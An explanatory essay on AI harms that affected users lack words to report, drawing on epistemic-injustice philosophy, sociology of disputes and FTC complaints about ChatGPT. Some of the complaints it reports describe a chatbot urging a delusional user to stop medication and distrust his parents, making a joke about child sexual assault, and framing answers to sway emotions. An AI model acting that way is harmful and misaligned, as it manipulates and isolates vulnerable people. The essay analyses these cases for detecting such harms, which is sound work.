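# Detecting AI harms that affected users lack the concepts to describe

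## How a harm can go unreported for want of a name

An AI system can hurt people who have no word for what happened to them. Some don't report it. Others describe it in terms that fit badly, and whoever reads the complaint files it as something else. An unnamed harm is one for which the people affected, or the body they would report it to, have no fitting concept. Such harms are hard to detect because nearly every method of collecting reports starts with someone's description. The theory on this subject comes from philosophy and the sociology of law, and the practical work comes from the companies, regulators and researchers who keep records of what AI systems do wrong.

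In one example, a parent wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, about a conversation with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT after a son's funeral. The letter began, "This may not be the right place for this but". By the parent's account, ChatGPT "confessed" during the conversation that it had made a joke about sexually assaulting a child. The parent kept screenshots but deleted every conversation and then the app. The letter is among the complaints in FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), which the news outlet obtained through a public records request. FedScoop could not verify any of the complaints, according to its accompanying article, *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*.

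The parent can say roughly what happened, but not what kind of wrong it was. The parent calls it "abhorrent", "disturbing" and "shocking", but doesn't mention OpenAI, cite a law or request anything. By contrast, a customer in the same file who ran into an undisclosed cap on GPT-4 use cited Section 5 of the FTC Act, listed misleading representations and omitted facts, and asked for a formal investigation. The label "offensive output" doesn't adequately describe the parent's experience, because it would also cover a crude joke told to a bored teenager and it leaves out the funeral, which was most of the injury.

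Other complainants coined words or borrowed them. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* prints several FTC complaints about ChatGPT. The phrase in the headline comes from a Virginia user who had gone more than 24 hours without sleep for fear of assassination. A North Carolina user accused the company of stealing a "soulprint". A Florida user, left doubting their own perception and identity by a long and intimate exchange, wrote of negligence and failure to warn, terms from the law of accidents and defective products.

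### Lacking the concept and not being believed

Miranda Fricker gave the standard account of this problem in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). In Fricker's account, hermeneutical injustice (hermeneutics is the study of interpretation) occurs when "a gap in collective interpretive resources puts someone at an unfair disadvantage" in making sense of their social experiences. Oliveira's *Hermeneutic Injustices* breaks the account into three conditions. First, one group has more power than another. Second, the imbalance keeps the weaker group from participating equally in the practices that produce shared meanings, such as journalism, politics, academia and law. Fricker calls this exclusion hermeneutical marginalization. Third, as a result, the weaker group lacks suitable concepts for its own experiences, while the stronger group has them. The stock example is Carmita Wood, who gave "personal reasons"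 for leaving a job because the term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use.

An unnamed harm is not an injustice in Fricker's sense unless it meets the condition about exclusion. People who use a new product may lack a word for its effects only because nobody has had time to coin one, and that gap may close by itself. But where users have little say in the vocabulary, the word that is adopted may suit someone else's purposes. One complainant in the FTC file had told OpenAI's support staff that ChatGPT framed its answers to affect the user's emotions. By the complainant's account, the company attributed this to hallucination, the industry's term for confident false output, and advised checking information independently. But a manipulative answer can be entirely accurate, in which case checking the facts would not expose the manipulation.

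The gap can also lie entirely with the recipient. In her later essay *Epistemic Injustice and The Preservation of Ignorance*, Fricker recalls Joe, the hero of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, who is being stalked by a religious fanatic. Joe understands the situation perfectly and could explain it to almost anyone, but the police form has no box that fits it. Even when people have the right concept, a more familiar but wrong one may displace it. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, argues that filling gaps would not fix such cases.

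Testimonial injustice is a different failure, in which a hearer's prejudice leads them to give a speaker less credibility. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, takes an example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé Dickie, but Dickie's father answers that there is female intuition, and then there are facts. Marge has all the concepts she needs, and he understands her accusation but doesn't believe it. This failure is easier for anyone collecting reports to repair, provided that someone wrote the disbelieved report down, because a less prejudiced reader can go back to it.

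Each of the two failures makes the other worse. Shared concepts grow partly out of what people tell one another, so a group whose reports others habitually disbelieve contributes less to those concepts, and its members then find it harder to make their next report understood. Someone reading complaint files may doubt the "soulprint" letter without being prejudiced, since Fricker allows that hearers must use rough generalisations to judge credibility and that some of these are sound. But strange vocabulary is poor evidence for or against a complaint, because people invent terms both when they lack a concept and when they are deluded, and a user whose delusion a chatbot has worsened may be doing both at once.

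### Naming, blaming and claiming

Sociologists of law described the same problem a quarter of a century before Fricker's book. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981) asked what has to happen before there is a dispute for a court to deal with. They imagined a population living downwind of a nuclear test site, some of whom have developed cancer without knowing it. They call this an unperceived injurious experience, and it must go through three transformations before it reaches any institution.

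Naming comes first, when a person tells themselves that an experience has harmed them. Shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years took trouble breathing for granted. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a ground for compensation only when they came to see this as a problem. Blaming turns the perceived injury into a grievance. The person believes that a particular party is at fault and that something might be done, so a complaint about the weather is not a grievance. Claiming occurs when the person voices the grievance to the party they hold responsible and asks for a remedy. If that party refuses, or delays in a way that feels like refusal, the claim becomes a dispute.

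By these definitions, the bereaved parent completed the naming stage and perhaps half of the blaming stage, since the letter blames "it", the chatbot. The parent made no claim, because the letter went to a regulator and asked for nothing. In another FTC complaint, from Utah, a mother reported that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was in a delusional breakdown, to stop taking his medication and to regard his parents as dangerous. Nothing in the complaint suggests that the son felt injured, and his mother did the naming and blaming for him. She had not approached OpenAI because she could not find a contact number.

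In the 1981 model, a person can complete the "naming" step without having a name for the harm. A worker who thinks "this breathing is not right" has completed it without the word "asbestosis". The model therefore has no separate category for people who know that something bad happened, and even know whom to blame, but cannot describe it in a way that a stranger could act on. That category is the important one for unnamed harms, so it makes sense to divide the model's first step into noticing a harm and being able to describe it.

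Felstiner and colleagues held that most injuries are never raised with the party responsible. They concluded that reforms such as small claims courts and waived court fees may widen the inequality they were meant to reduce. These reforms help people who have already turned an experience into a dispute, and class and education may determine who gets that far. Improvements to AI reporting may have the same effect if they only help users who are already prepared to submit a report.

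The model has weaknesses, some of which the original paper acknowledges. Someone must decide what counts as an injury. If researchers impose a definition, they may miss harms outside it, but if they let people use their own definitions, the count will include things that aren't comparable. Asking about symptoms can also change whether a worker feels ill. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* (Fitzgerald and Dickins, 1981), a companion article in the same journal, adds that the stages have no clear boundaries and that many unperceived injuries cannot be recorded.

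### A chain of proportions

The figures below are invented to illustrate the losses. Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people in a way that has no name. The right-hand column shows what happens if twice as many of those who notice the harm can describe it and the later rates stay the same.

| Stage | People left | Share of previous stage | People left if twice as many can describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
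| Harmed | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| Notice the harm | 600 | 60% | 600 |
| Can describe it | 200 | 33% | 400 |
| Report it | 50 | 25% | 100 |
| Have the report accepted | 20 | 40% | 40 |

The share of harms that reach the record is the product of the shares that pass each step: 0.6 × 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 2%. Doubling the share of users who can describe the harm therefore doubles the number of records, from 20 to 40.

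That holds only if the rates at the later steps stay the same, and there are good reasons they might not. The 200 people who have just found words for the harm may be less sure of themselves than the first 200. If they report at half the old rate, they add 25 reports instead of 50, and the record grows to 30. If the reviewers have time to accept only 20 reports, or reject whatever matches no category on their list, the record does not grow at all. It could also grow more than expected. People who come across a name in public may decide that their experience is worth reporting, and if half of the 400 then report, the record grows to 80.

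Improving a step that loses fewer people can add more records. Noticing and describing lose 400 people each, reporting loses 150 and acceptance loses 30. Yet if the other steps stayed the same, perfect noticing would multiply the records by 1.7, perfect description by three and perfect reporting by four. These are upper limits, because no step can retain more than 100% of people. They are far off, and they don't account for the resources needed to approach them, but they are a reason not to improve one step and neglect the rest.

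A total may also not show which groups the records come from, which was the worry about small claims courts. Suppose the 1,000 users are split into two groups of 500. In each group 300 notice the harm, but 160 of the first group can describe it and only 40 of the second. At the original rates for the later steps, the first group ends with 16 records and the second with 4. A simpler form that doubles the reporting rate raises these to 32 and 8. Finding words for the second group, so that 240 of its members can describe the harm, produces 16 and 24 instead. Both measures bring the total to 40, so the total alone would not distinguish them.

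With real systems, usually only the reports that reach the end of the chain are visible. Gizmodo obtained 93 complaints about ChatGPT covering about a year, when OpenAI said about 700 million people used the chatbot each week. Some of the 93 concerned cancelled subscriptions and fake websites. Such a small number is consistent with either very little harm or a great deal of harm that went unreported because cases dropped out at any of the four steps.

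### The channels and their categories

A feedback channel is any route users have for telling a company or a regulator about a system, such as a thumbs-down button, a support ticket or a formal complaint. Consumer Sentinel, the database that holds the FTC complaints, is one. An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency does not respond to each complaint but uses them to spot fraud trends and direct its investigations. This approach serves the customer with the undisclosed usage cap better than it serves the parent.

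An AI incident database collects events in which an AI system is implicated in harm (some definitions of an incident also include near misses). Most entries come from news reports and public submissions, so a journalist or submitter has usually already put the event into words. Anything lost earlier in the reporting chain is therefore missing from the database too.

Both kinds of record need a harm taxonomy, the list of categories under which staff or software file each report. A taxonomy makes reports countable, but it also determines in advance which differences will show up in the counts. In the FTC file, the parent's letter is tagged "Misconduct Other-Other Update", and so is a complaint about undisclosed charges for a coding tool. Whatever the tag means inside the agency, a search for it would return both complaints.

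Red-teaming can find harms that no user would have noticed or described, because testers deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully. But testers need some idea of what a fault looks like. *Co-Construction Blindness and Asymmetric Epistemic Vulnerability in Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues that standard evaluation cannot detect one kind of feedback loop between users and chatbots, because the system harms people's understanding by doing well what its designers intended. To a technically informed evaluator, such a system looks consistent and reliable.

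Once reports are in, somebody has to label them, and the usual check on the labels is rater agreement. Two people label the same cases separately, and a statistic called kappa measures how far they agree beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The correction for chance matters most for rare categories, and a newly named harm will generally be rare in the files. In another invented example, two raters read 100 reports and each finds 10 cases of the new harm, but only five of these are the same reports. They agree on 90 of the 100, but 85 of those are reports that neither rater picked. Two people who each chose 10 reports at random would agree on 82 on average, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A figure like that may mean that the definition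 is vague or that the raters need training. A high kappa doesn't prove that a category fits, because two raters who always file letters like the bereaved parent's under offensive content would agree perfectly.

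## Finding out why a harm goes undescribed

A regulator that wanted to learn about unnamed harms could publish a glossary, add a text box to its complaint form, interview users' relatives or examine chat logs. Each method would reveal some harms and miss others, because people fail to describe their experiences for different reasons. Fricker's account gives one reason, that nobody has the concept yet, and philosophers have since added several more. Which method might work in a particular case depends on the reason.

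### Missing words and ignored ones

When nobody has the concept for a harm, AI systems can add a further difficulty to the exclusion that Fricker described. Milano and Prunkl (2024), in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, examine the automated inference of facts about a person from personal data. They write that Facebook's news feed profiles users by fine-grained, machine-generated categories of similarity, which often match no social category that people would recognise. A user whom such a system treats badly can't say that the company mistreats people like them, because nobody knows which other people the system has grouped with them.

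Milano and Prunkl point out that clear examples of a missing concept often emerge only in retrospect, since noticing the gap takes some idea of the concept that would fill it. The best sign available at the time may be that people comparing accounts recognise one another's stories but keep using different words for them. In that case, the concept is probably missing. Free-text reports might reveal this pattern, especially if the people who wrote them can talk to each other, but a menu of categories can't, because someone would have had to think of the category first.

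Sometimes the people affected already have a good word for the harm, but the institution doesn't use it. Falbo credits Gaile Pohlhaus with the term "willful hermeneutical ignorance", which describes the refusal of people in dominant positions to adopt concepts that marginalised groups have already developed. Kristie Dotson coined "contributory injustice" for the wrong that results when they keep using prejudiced concepts instead. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, locates the wrong in the refusal itself, because the hearer could learn a new concept to understand the speaker but declines to.

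Some of these failures involve no refusal. Trystan Goetze distinguished whether a concept exists from whether it is available in a particular setting, as Dougherty (2023) explains in *Toward an Agential Conception of Hermeneutical Injustice*. Wendy Sanford, one of Fricker's cases, became depressed after her son was born in the 1960s and thought it was a personal failing. The concept of postpartum depression existed, but only in limited social and medical circles. Sanford herself lacked access to it, but in a complaints office the clerk may be the one who lacks the relevant concept.

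One AI example is content moderation on social media, where software scans posts using rigid categories that are supposed to work without knowledge of the context. Milano and Prunkl object that this treats users as passive people in need of protection and gives them no way to change the categories. A community might have an exact word for a type of abuse its members suffer and still have to report it as harassment or spam.

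To identify this cause, an investigator can look for a term that the affected people use but that is absent from the recipient's files. Explaining the term to the recipient's staff then helps to distinguish ignorance from refusal. Staff who had never heard it may start using it. If they still file the reports under the old heading after several explanations, they fit Pohlhaus's description. The recipient has to fix the problem by giving the affected group a say in the harm taxonomy. With only a text box, users could enter the term, but staff would translate it back into the old category.

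### When another idea gets in first

Falbo's main example of a concept that crowds out a better one is the "golden boy". The public has had the concept of a rapist for decades, but tends to picture a stranger, a loner or a monster. Brock Turner, a Stanford student athlete who sexually assaulted an unconscious woman, instead fitted the picture of a golden boy, a popular and privileged young man with a great future. Falbo argues that concepts assign people to roles and set expectations about how to treat them, so a new or accurate concept has to compete with the ones already in place.

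People can also have the concept for a harm and still fail to recognize it in their own case. Dougherty reports Katharine Jenkins's list of myths about domestic abuse, including that it is always physical and that a genuine victim leaves at once. People who believe such myths have a concept of abuse that is too narrow to include what happened to them. Dougherty also takes an example from Hilkje Hänel about an invented student, Anna, who knows what gender discrimination is. When a less successful male classmate gets funding for graduate school and she doesn't, she fails to see it as discrimination because she believes that academia rewards merit.

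In *From Conceptual Lacuna to Conceptual Distortion*, Delgado-Verges (2026) argues that even concepts from the neurodiversity and Mad Pride movements, which offer alternatives to the medical view of mental difference, can become distorted and add to the injustice they were meant to relieve. The same could happen to a name coined for an AI harm.

The AI counterpart of Anna is a job applicant rejected by screening software. She knows that marking women down is discrimination, but she assumes that her CV lacked something. The employer may even offer a plausible explanation, such as a missing qualification, and she may accept it. Milano and Prunkl observe that a statistical analysis could show that the policy is unfair to her demographic group and that the explanation is misleading. OpenAI support staff similarly supplied a ready-made concept when they reportedly attributed emotionally slanted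 answers to hallucination.

People in this position often reveal it by reporting events that fit a known concept and then explaining them away. Publicizing the concept won't help much, because they have already heard of it. Questions about particular events are more likely to reveal the harm. Someone who would answer no to "Did the chatbot manipulate you?" may answer yes when asked whether it urged them to stay each time they tried to leave.

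Fricker holds that no agent perpetrates hermeneutical injustice, because it is purely structural. Dougherty disagrees. In her invented case, Clare's wife Sarah threatens her and throws things. Clare has seen advertisements for domestic violence services, but tells herself that she provoked Sarah or that Sarah had a bad day at work. Sarah has also insisted on moving across the country and gets angry whenever Clare tries to make friends. Clare has the concept of domestic violence, but popular myths already make it hard for her to apply it to herself, and Sarah is responsible for isolating her from the people who might have corrected her.

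The argument carries over to AI only in part. Dougherty counts an injustice as agential when it arises directly from someone's intentional acts, even if that person doesn't foresee all the effects. It is doubtful that a chatbot has such intentions. But the Utah mother who wrote to the FTC said that ChatGPT was telling her son to regard his parents as dangerous, and if it did, it was driving him away from the people most likely to recognise what was happening. Epistemic domination, a notion Mollema takes from Keith Harris, fits such cases better. It is a relation in which one party can control what evidence another gets. It requires no intention, and it isn't always wrong, since parents have this power over small children.

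For this cause, the investigator should find out who controls what the person hears and whether the same party also runs the complaint channel. If so, a feedback button in the chat window is unlikely to work. Reports from relatives and friends could work, as could a channel that neither the company nor the system controls.

### What a single user cannot see

Personalisation can isolate people without anyone intending it. Milano and Prunkl call the result epistemic fragmentation, in which people have little or no access to information about one another's circumstances. People in a seminar room hear the same talk and know who else is there, but someone watching a video recommended by YouTube doesn't know who else received the recommendation, or why.

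Researchers, not the people affected, discovered the problem in two cases. In one, setting the user's gender to female on Google's advertising settings page led to fewer adverts for high-paying jobs. In the other, an American health-care algorithm used a year's medical costs as a measure of how ill patients were. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. The patients did not know that an algorithm was involved, and scientists found the disparity while running routine statistical checks on a hospital's data.

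No individual report could have revealed the harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 30% of the job adverts a site shows to men are for well-paid work, compared with 20% of those it shows to women. A woman who looks at ten adverts has a 68% chance of seeing two or fewer well-paid ones, and a man has a 38% chance, so she can infer very little from seeing only two, even if she somehow knows both rates. In 1,000 adverts shown to each group, the expected counts of well-paid ones are 300 for men and 200 for women. If the adverts are independent draws, the difference between the counts typically varies by about 19 through chance, so a gap of 100 is very unlikely to be luck.

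This is the cause if the person couldn't detect the harm however closely they studied their own case. An audit or pooled data from many users might then succeed where a complaint form would receive nothing. Fragmentation comes in degrees. Milano and Prunkl acknowledge that the internet has made it easier than ever for members of marginalised groups to find each other, and that some isolation is welcome because it lets people explore ideas unobserved. Chatbot users can post disturbing conversations for others to compare with their own, but people can't do this with adverts they never saw.

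Personalised systems may also affect who encounters a concept. *Beyond Distributive Justice* (Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues, 2026) describes how targeted advertising can withhold a concept, as when Alzheimer's campaigns target older people and a younger person never connects their early symptoms with the disease. The paper also describes how such advertising can distort a concept, as when repeated adverts with broad symptom checklists encourage people to conclude wrongly that they have ADHD.

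Their evidence is suggestive at best. It consists of simulations and an exploratory analysis of British surveys from 1986–87 about AIDS advertising, in which heterosexual respondents were less likely than homosexual ones to report high exposure to the campaign. This shows that the campaign reached the two groups unevenly, but not that unexposed people lacked a concept. The adverts also predated online targeting.

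Some people have the relevant facts and still perceive no harm, unlike the patients in the hospital data, who would presumably have objected as soon as someone showed them the figures. Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, studied "dark patterns", interface designs that push users into purchases, subscriptions or giving up data. Their respondents, especially the younger ones, often recognised the designs but were unsure what harm they might suffer. In chatbot-related delusions, part of the harm may be the loss of the insight needed to recognise it.

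It helps to ask whether the person would object if they knew everything the investigator knows. If they would, they lack information. If they wouldn't, the investigator has to justify calling it a harm, a difficulty Felstiner and colleagues met with unperceived injuries. Either way, waiting for a complaint won't work, so the evidence has to come from outcomes such as money spent or sleep lost, from relatives, from logs, or from red-teaming.

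### Feelings as early evidence

People often have a feeling about a harm before they have a concept for it. The philosopher Alison Jaggar, in *Love and Knowledge* (1989), gave the standard argument for taking such feelings seriously. She called emotions that conflict with a society's dominant perceptions and values "outlaw emotions". For example, a woman might feel uncomfortable or afraid when she hears sexual banter that she is expected to find flattering. On her own, she may be unable to name the experience and may suspect that she is a prude or paranoid. If others share the feeling, they have the beginnings of a rival view of what is happening.

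Jaggar claims that people can have such emotions before they consciously recognise what is wrong. Someone may realise that they are being coerced or are in danger only after reflecting on a puzzling irritation or fear. But she also thinks that feelings involve concepts. To describe oneself as angry is already to see oneself as wronged, and a woman's anger at one man's persistence becomes feminist anger when she sees his behaviour as part of a widespread pattern. An outlaw emotion therefore needs at least the start of a critical view, which it then helps to develop. "I felt uneasy" may come from an earlier stage of this process than "I was furious at them", so its lack of detail is a reason for people collecting reports to ask a follow-up question.

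*End User Accounts of Dark Patterns as Felt Manipulation* (Gray, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence about software. The researchers surveyed 169 people in English and Mandarin, 103 of them in China, about a time when an app or website had made them feel manipulated, and interviewed nine. They cut the answers into 609 pieces, printed each on a card and sorted the cards by theme. They then arranged 208 of the cards by how far into using a product people became suspicious.

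| Basis of the suspicion | Cards |
|---|---|
| Initial judgment | 24 |
| Inspection of details | 82 |
| Sense of being persuaded | 34 |
| General conclusion about the product | 14 |
| Undesired interaction | 30 |
| Negative results | 24 |

Some people reported only an intuition, or that "something seemed to be wrong". Others realised only after the damage, such as an interviewee who ordered a face cream and later found that she had a subscription. The feeling that something is wrong can therefore come well before an explanation, or too late to protect the person. Of the ten negative emotions people were asked to rate, those they had felt strongly were mostly upset, hostility, irritability and distress. Few reported much guilt or shame.

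One interviewee, Liu, had used a Chinese fitness app that paid users for their steps. She had to recruit other people to keep up her earnings, and she stopped when she became afraid of getting too involved. She called the app's creators abhorrent but couldn't blame them fully, because they had broken no law and it was hard to know by what standard to judge them. Despite her strong feelings, she struggled to describe what was wrong with the app, and eventually borrowed a concept, calling it a variation of multi-level marketing.

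The study can't show how many people would have reported such feelings unprompted. The survey's questions were about manipulation, so they supplied the concept that someone with an unnamed harm may lack. The finding that 79.3% of respondents believed apps or websites were designed to manipulate them has the same limitation. The list of emotions was also entirely negative.

Many people call a technology "creepy" when they can't otherwise explain their objections to it. Slate's *Why Do We Love To Call New Technologies “Creepy”?* (2012) calls the word a crutch and gives the example of facial recognition in bars. Tene and Polonetsky, in *A Theory of Creepy*, suggest that people need the word because technology has changed faster than the community norms that once guided them, often leaving them with only "a fleeting intuition" of right and wrong. Woźniak, Karolus and colleagues (2021), in *Creepy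 Technology*, reviewed how researchers use the word and found it applied to voice assistants, driverless cars, headphones and toilets. In privacy research it usually meant an often unspoken expectation that a technology will violate the user's ethical principles.

According to the University of Copenhagen (2022), Irina Shklovski and her colleagues count an app as creepy when it violates the user's boundaries, does so unexpectedly and poses an ambiguous threat. Once users can say what the threat is, it is no longer ambiguous, so a cluster of "creepy" complaints about a single feature may indicate that users lack a concept for the harm.

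A fall in such complaints is harder to interpret. People may have found a better word, the company may have fixed the feature, or users may have grown used to it. For *Still Creepy After All These Years*, Seberger, Shklovski and colleagues (2022) gave 751 people scenarios about an imaginary app that identifies music. Discomfort tended to go with less willingness to keep using the app. But where the description of its data practices was vague and matched what people expected of real apps, discomfort apparently wasn't enough to put them off. The researchers conclude that discomfort has become a normal part of using apps. The study measured intentions towards a fictional product, so it provides little evidence of how quickly real complaints decline. *Revealing Cumulative Risks in Online Personal Information (2022)* nonetheless describes a similar pattern in earlier work by Shklovski, in which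 people can justify using an app and put the creepiness out of mind, even though it remains.

### Discomfort without harm

Feeling wronged doesn't prove that anyone has done wrong. *On Creepiness as the Standard of Review in Privacy Debates* (2011) urged people to stop judging privacy practices by creepiness, at least in law, and to discuss what counts as "actual harm". Shklovski herself emphasises that users may feel uncomfortable when nothing is objectively wrong, for example when a technical safeguard already protects their data. Respondents in the survey by Gray and colleagues took misspellings, glitches and awkward design as signs of manipulation. Jaggar warns that gut responses can include visceral racism, and that emotions are open to dispute even though they are indispensable to knowledge.

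Her test for which emotions to trust is weak. She proposes that appropriate emotions are those characteristic of a society in which everyone thrives, or those that help to bring one about. She admits that this is extremely vague and may verge on tautology. She adds that subordinated people have a less distorted view of society, so their emotional responses are more likely to be appropriate. Even if that is true on average, we can't use it to decide whether a particular user's unease about a chatbot is justified.

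Evidence other than the feeling itself could settle, or at least help settle, whether users' unease reflects a real harm. Investigators can change the suspect feature, keep everything else the same and see whether the unease goes away. They can check whether uneasy users later lose more money, sleep or friends than users who felt fine. If people who have had no contact with each other object to the same feature, that is also some evidence, though weaker if they have all read the same news story. If the unease disappears once someone explains how the system works, it probably came from a misunderstanding, unless the explanation is misleading, as with the rejected job applicant.

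The objection is much stronger against treating discomfort as proof of harm than against using it to decide which reports to investigate. Reviewers who demand proof of harm before investigating a report will, in practice, compare it with a list of known harms, and so miss harms that have not been named. A sensible procedure would accept vague complaints freely but require much better evidence before concluding that a system has hurt people. A lack of complaints is also poor evidence that a system is harmless if people can get used to discomfort.

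### Injustice or bad luck

Not everyone who struggles to express an experience is a victim of injustice. Fricker's definition requires hermeneutical marginalization and, as Dougherty notes, an experience that is significant. A user who can't describe the slightly odd tone of a chatbot's voice doesn't meet the second requirement. A wealthy technology executive who feels strangely empty after months of confiding in a chatbot, and has no word for it, meets the second but not the first, because nobody has excluded technology executives from shaping the public vocabulary. Fricker would call this epistemic bad luck. A home-care worker with no word for what a scheduling algorithm does to her days has a stronger case if employers and software firms invented all the terms for discussing it.

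Dougherty would drop the requirement of marginalization. Anna's trouble came from a prejudiced story about academia and Clare's came partly from her wife, and neither depended on a gap that marginalization had left in shared concepts. On this broader view, even the executive could suffer an injustice, for example if the company had discovered the effect and deliberately hidden it. Fragmentation is a harder case, because personalisation isolates rich and poor alike. Milano and Prunkl argue that fragmentation becomes unjust because its effects fall disproportionately on groups that already suffer discrimination, but someone would have to check this for each system.

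People who collect reports don't need to settle any of this before accepting one, since the executive and the care worker both need help. The distinction matters afterwards, because a gap that comes from exclusion is less likely to close by itself.

### When the AI has the wrong concepts

So far, the system has caused a harm and people have failed to describe it. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) makes a separate claim, that generative models themselves misread or erase the experience of marginalised groups, which it calls generative hermeneutical ignorance. Its example comes from a blogger's comments on a set of images from the image generator Midjourney, in which a time traveller takes group selfies with people of the past. Native Americans and feudal Japanese warriors beam at the camera like modern Americans, and Spanish conquistadors smile beside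 Aztec warriors. The paper argues that the images erase differences in how cultures use facial expressions, along with a history of violence.

They distinguish this from what they call hermeneutical access injustice, in which a system gives some groups worse access to knowledge. They cite a test in which GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, was asked about an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants and gave lower average death tolls in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. Mollema goes further, arguing that large language models suppress differences in how cultures conceptualise the world and so gradually erode non-Western ways of conceptualising it. He calls this generative hermeneutical erasure.

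The smile example illustrates the problem well, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one slideshow from March 2023. We can't infer from it how often such images occur or what later models produce. The theoretical contrast between people and models is also shaky. Kay and colleagues hold that people can address ordinary hermeneutical injustice through dialogue and education, whereas a model's ignorance stems from the limits of the technology. But in Pohlhaus's cases, dialogue fails because the listener refuses to learn, and developers can retrain a model. Mollema's claim about erosion concerns a long-term trend, so testing it would require comparing, over years, how people describe their own lives.

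The claim still matters for detection, because a user who asks a chatbot to help write a complaint may get back a fluent letter in which familiar terms have replaced their own. Software that summarises complaints for a regulator could do the same to thousands of letters. Researchers could test for this by having a model summarise accounts written in a community's own vocabulary, then asking members of the community what is missing. Until someone has tested a particular system this way, anyone who uses it to sort reports should keep the original wording.

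### Matching the channel to the cause

These causes often occur together. The rejected job applicant accepts a misleading explanation and also can't see how the software treated anyone else, so asking her better questions would still leave her without enough evidence. The pairings below are inferences from how each failure works, because the philosophers argued from cases and did not compare reporting channels.

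| Cause | Question that identifies it | Channel that could work | Channel likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one has the concept | Do people recognise each other's stories but use different words? | Free-text reports, and discussion among those affected | Menu of categories |
| Institutions don't use the group's concept | Does a term circulate among those affected but not in the recipient's files? | Harm taxonomy that the group can amend | Text box whose contents staff recode under old headings |
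| Concept is distorted or misapplied | Does the person describe fitting events and then explain them away? | Questions about specific events | Publicity for the concept |
| Someone keeps the person from the concept | Who controls what the person hears, and who runs the complaints route? | Second-hand reports, and a channel outside the product | Feedback button inside the product |
| Personalisation prevents comparison | Could the person detect the harm from their own case alone? | Audits and pooled data from many users | Individual complaints |
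| Person perceives no harm | Would they object if they knew what the investigator knows? | Outcome data, relatives' accounts, logs and red-teaming | Anything that waits for the person to complain |

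## How naming earlier harms changed reporting

Sexual harassment, coercive control and long COVID all hurt people before they had names, and official counts now exist for each. The philosophers' cases leave open whether naming a harm is enough to get it recorded, and these counts offer a way to test that. But a law, a burst of publicity or a change in how officials record cases often comes with a new name or soon after it, and any of these could raise the counts on its own.

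### Carmita Wood's claim

Carmita Wood, an administrative assistant to a Cornell University professor, resigned after the stress of fending off his sexual advances made her physically ill, according to the documentary history *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (Baker, 2005). She then applied for unemployment benefits. Accounts of her case usually say she left for "personal reasons", a phrase that may not have been her own. *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975), a press release about her case, reported that the state's unemployment service had ruled her reasons "personal" and "non-compelling". If so, her description was lost when an official classified her account, and having better words for what happened might not have prevented that.

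In the press release, Wood called pinching, leering and propositions "as intolerable as poor lighting, safety hazards or insufficient ventilation". She was treating a supposedly private matter as a working condition that an employer ought to fix. Others had accepted it as normal. A nurse told the *New York Times* that it was "a working condition between doctors and nurses" that she had learned to work with, and a clerk's boss told her that it was all a joke.

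### Consciousness-raising

In the autumn of 1974 Lin Farley, a former Associated Press reporter, was teaching a Cornell course on women and work. She found little analysis of the subject to assign, so she used consciousness-raising, a method that feminists had already applied to rape, abortion and domestic violence. Members of a group describe their experiences of some part of life and look for what the accounts have in common. Farley's students talked about their jobs, so nobody needed a concept of harassment to contribute. Every one of them had quit or lost a job at least once because men's behaviour had made her too uncomfortable. When Wood came to Farley's office for help, the staff recognised the same story. Karen Sauvigné, one of Farley's colleagues, recalled that none of them had told anyone before.

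Fürst (2023), in *Closing the Conceptual Gap in Epistemic Injustice*, explains how people can have such a conversation without a word for the experience. Someone who has paid attention to an experience knows what it is like, but can't convey that knowledge directly. She can compare the experience with ones that do have names, such as intimidation, and describe the behaviour that caused it. A listener who has been through the same thing then recognises it, and the two share a concept of the feeling that this behaviour produces in people like them. A further step turns this into a public concept, which people who have never had the experience can also learn. An official deciding on Wood's benefits would need that public concept, although Farley's students could understand each other without it.

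The Cornell group chose the term "sexual harassment" while preparing publicity for a public meeting. According to Blakemore, they had also considered "coercion" and "intimidation". Farley later said that they all needed to be "talking about the same thing". The phrase covered everything on a list she gave to New York City's human rights commission, from constant leering to forced sexual relations. Some experiences still fitted badly. *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work*, Nemy's August 1975 report in the *New York Times*, quotes Susan Madar, who believed that an employer had passed her over because she wasn't attractive enough. Madar thought this was "more subtle, but the same thing", though it isn't on Farley's list. She also described how silence had set women against one another. Women whom men ignored resented those whom men pinched, and assumed they were playing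 along.

The organisers held the meeting, which they called a speak-out, on 4 May 1975. About 275 women came and about 20 testified. The organisers kept journalists out so that women could speak freely. Working Women United Institute's *Speak Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975) records testimony from a factory shop steward, a secretary and an assistant professor, among others. Speakers expressed self-blame and shame, as well as relief at being able to talk.

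Consciousness-raising finds patterns, but it can't show how common they are. Everyone in Farley's class had chosen a course on women and work, and a group that has discovered a shared story may start to fit new accounts to it. The organisers then gave a questionnaire to women at the speak-out and to members of a civil service union in Binghamton, New York, who were unfamiliar with the issue. More than 70% of the 185 respondents had experienced some form of harassment. Nemy's report combines the two groups. Separate figures would have been far more useful, because the union members had not chosen to attend a meeting about harassment.

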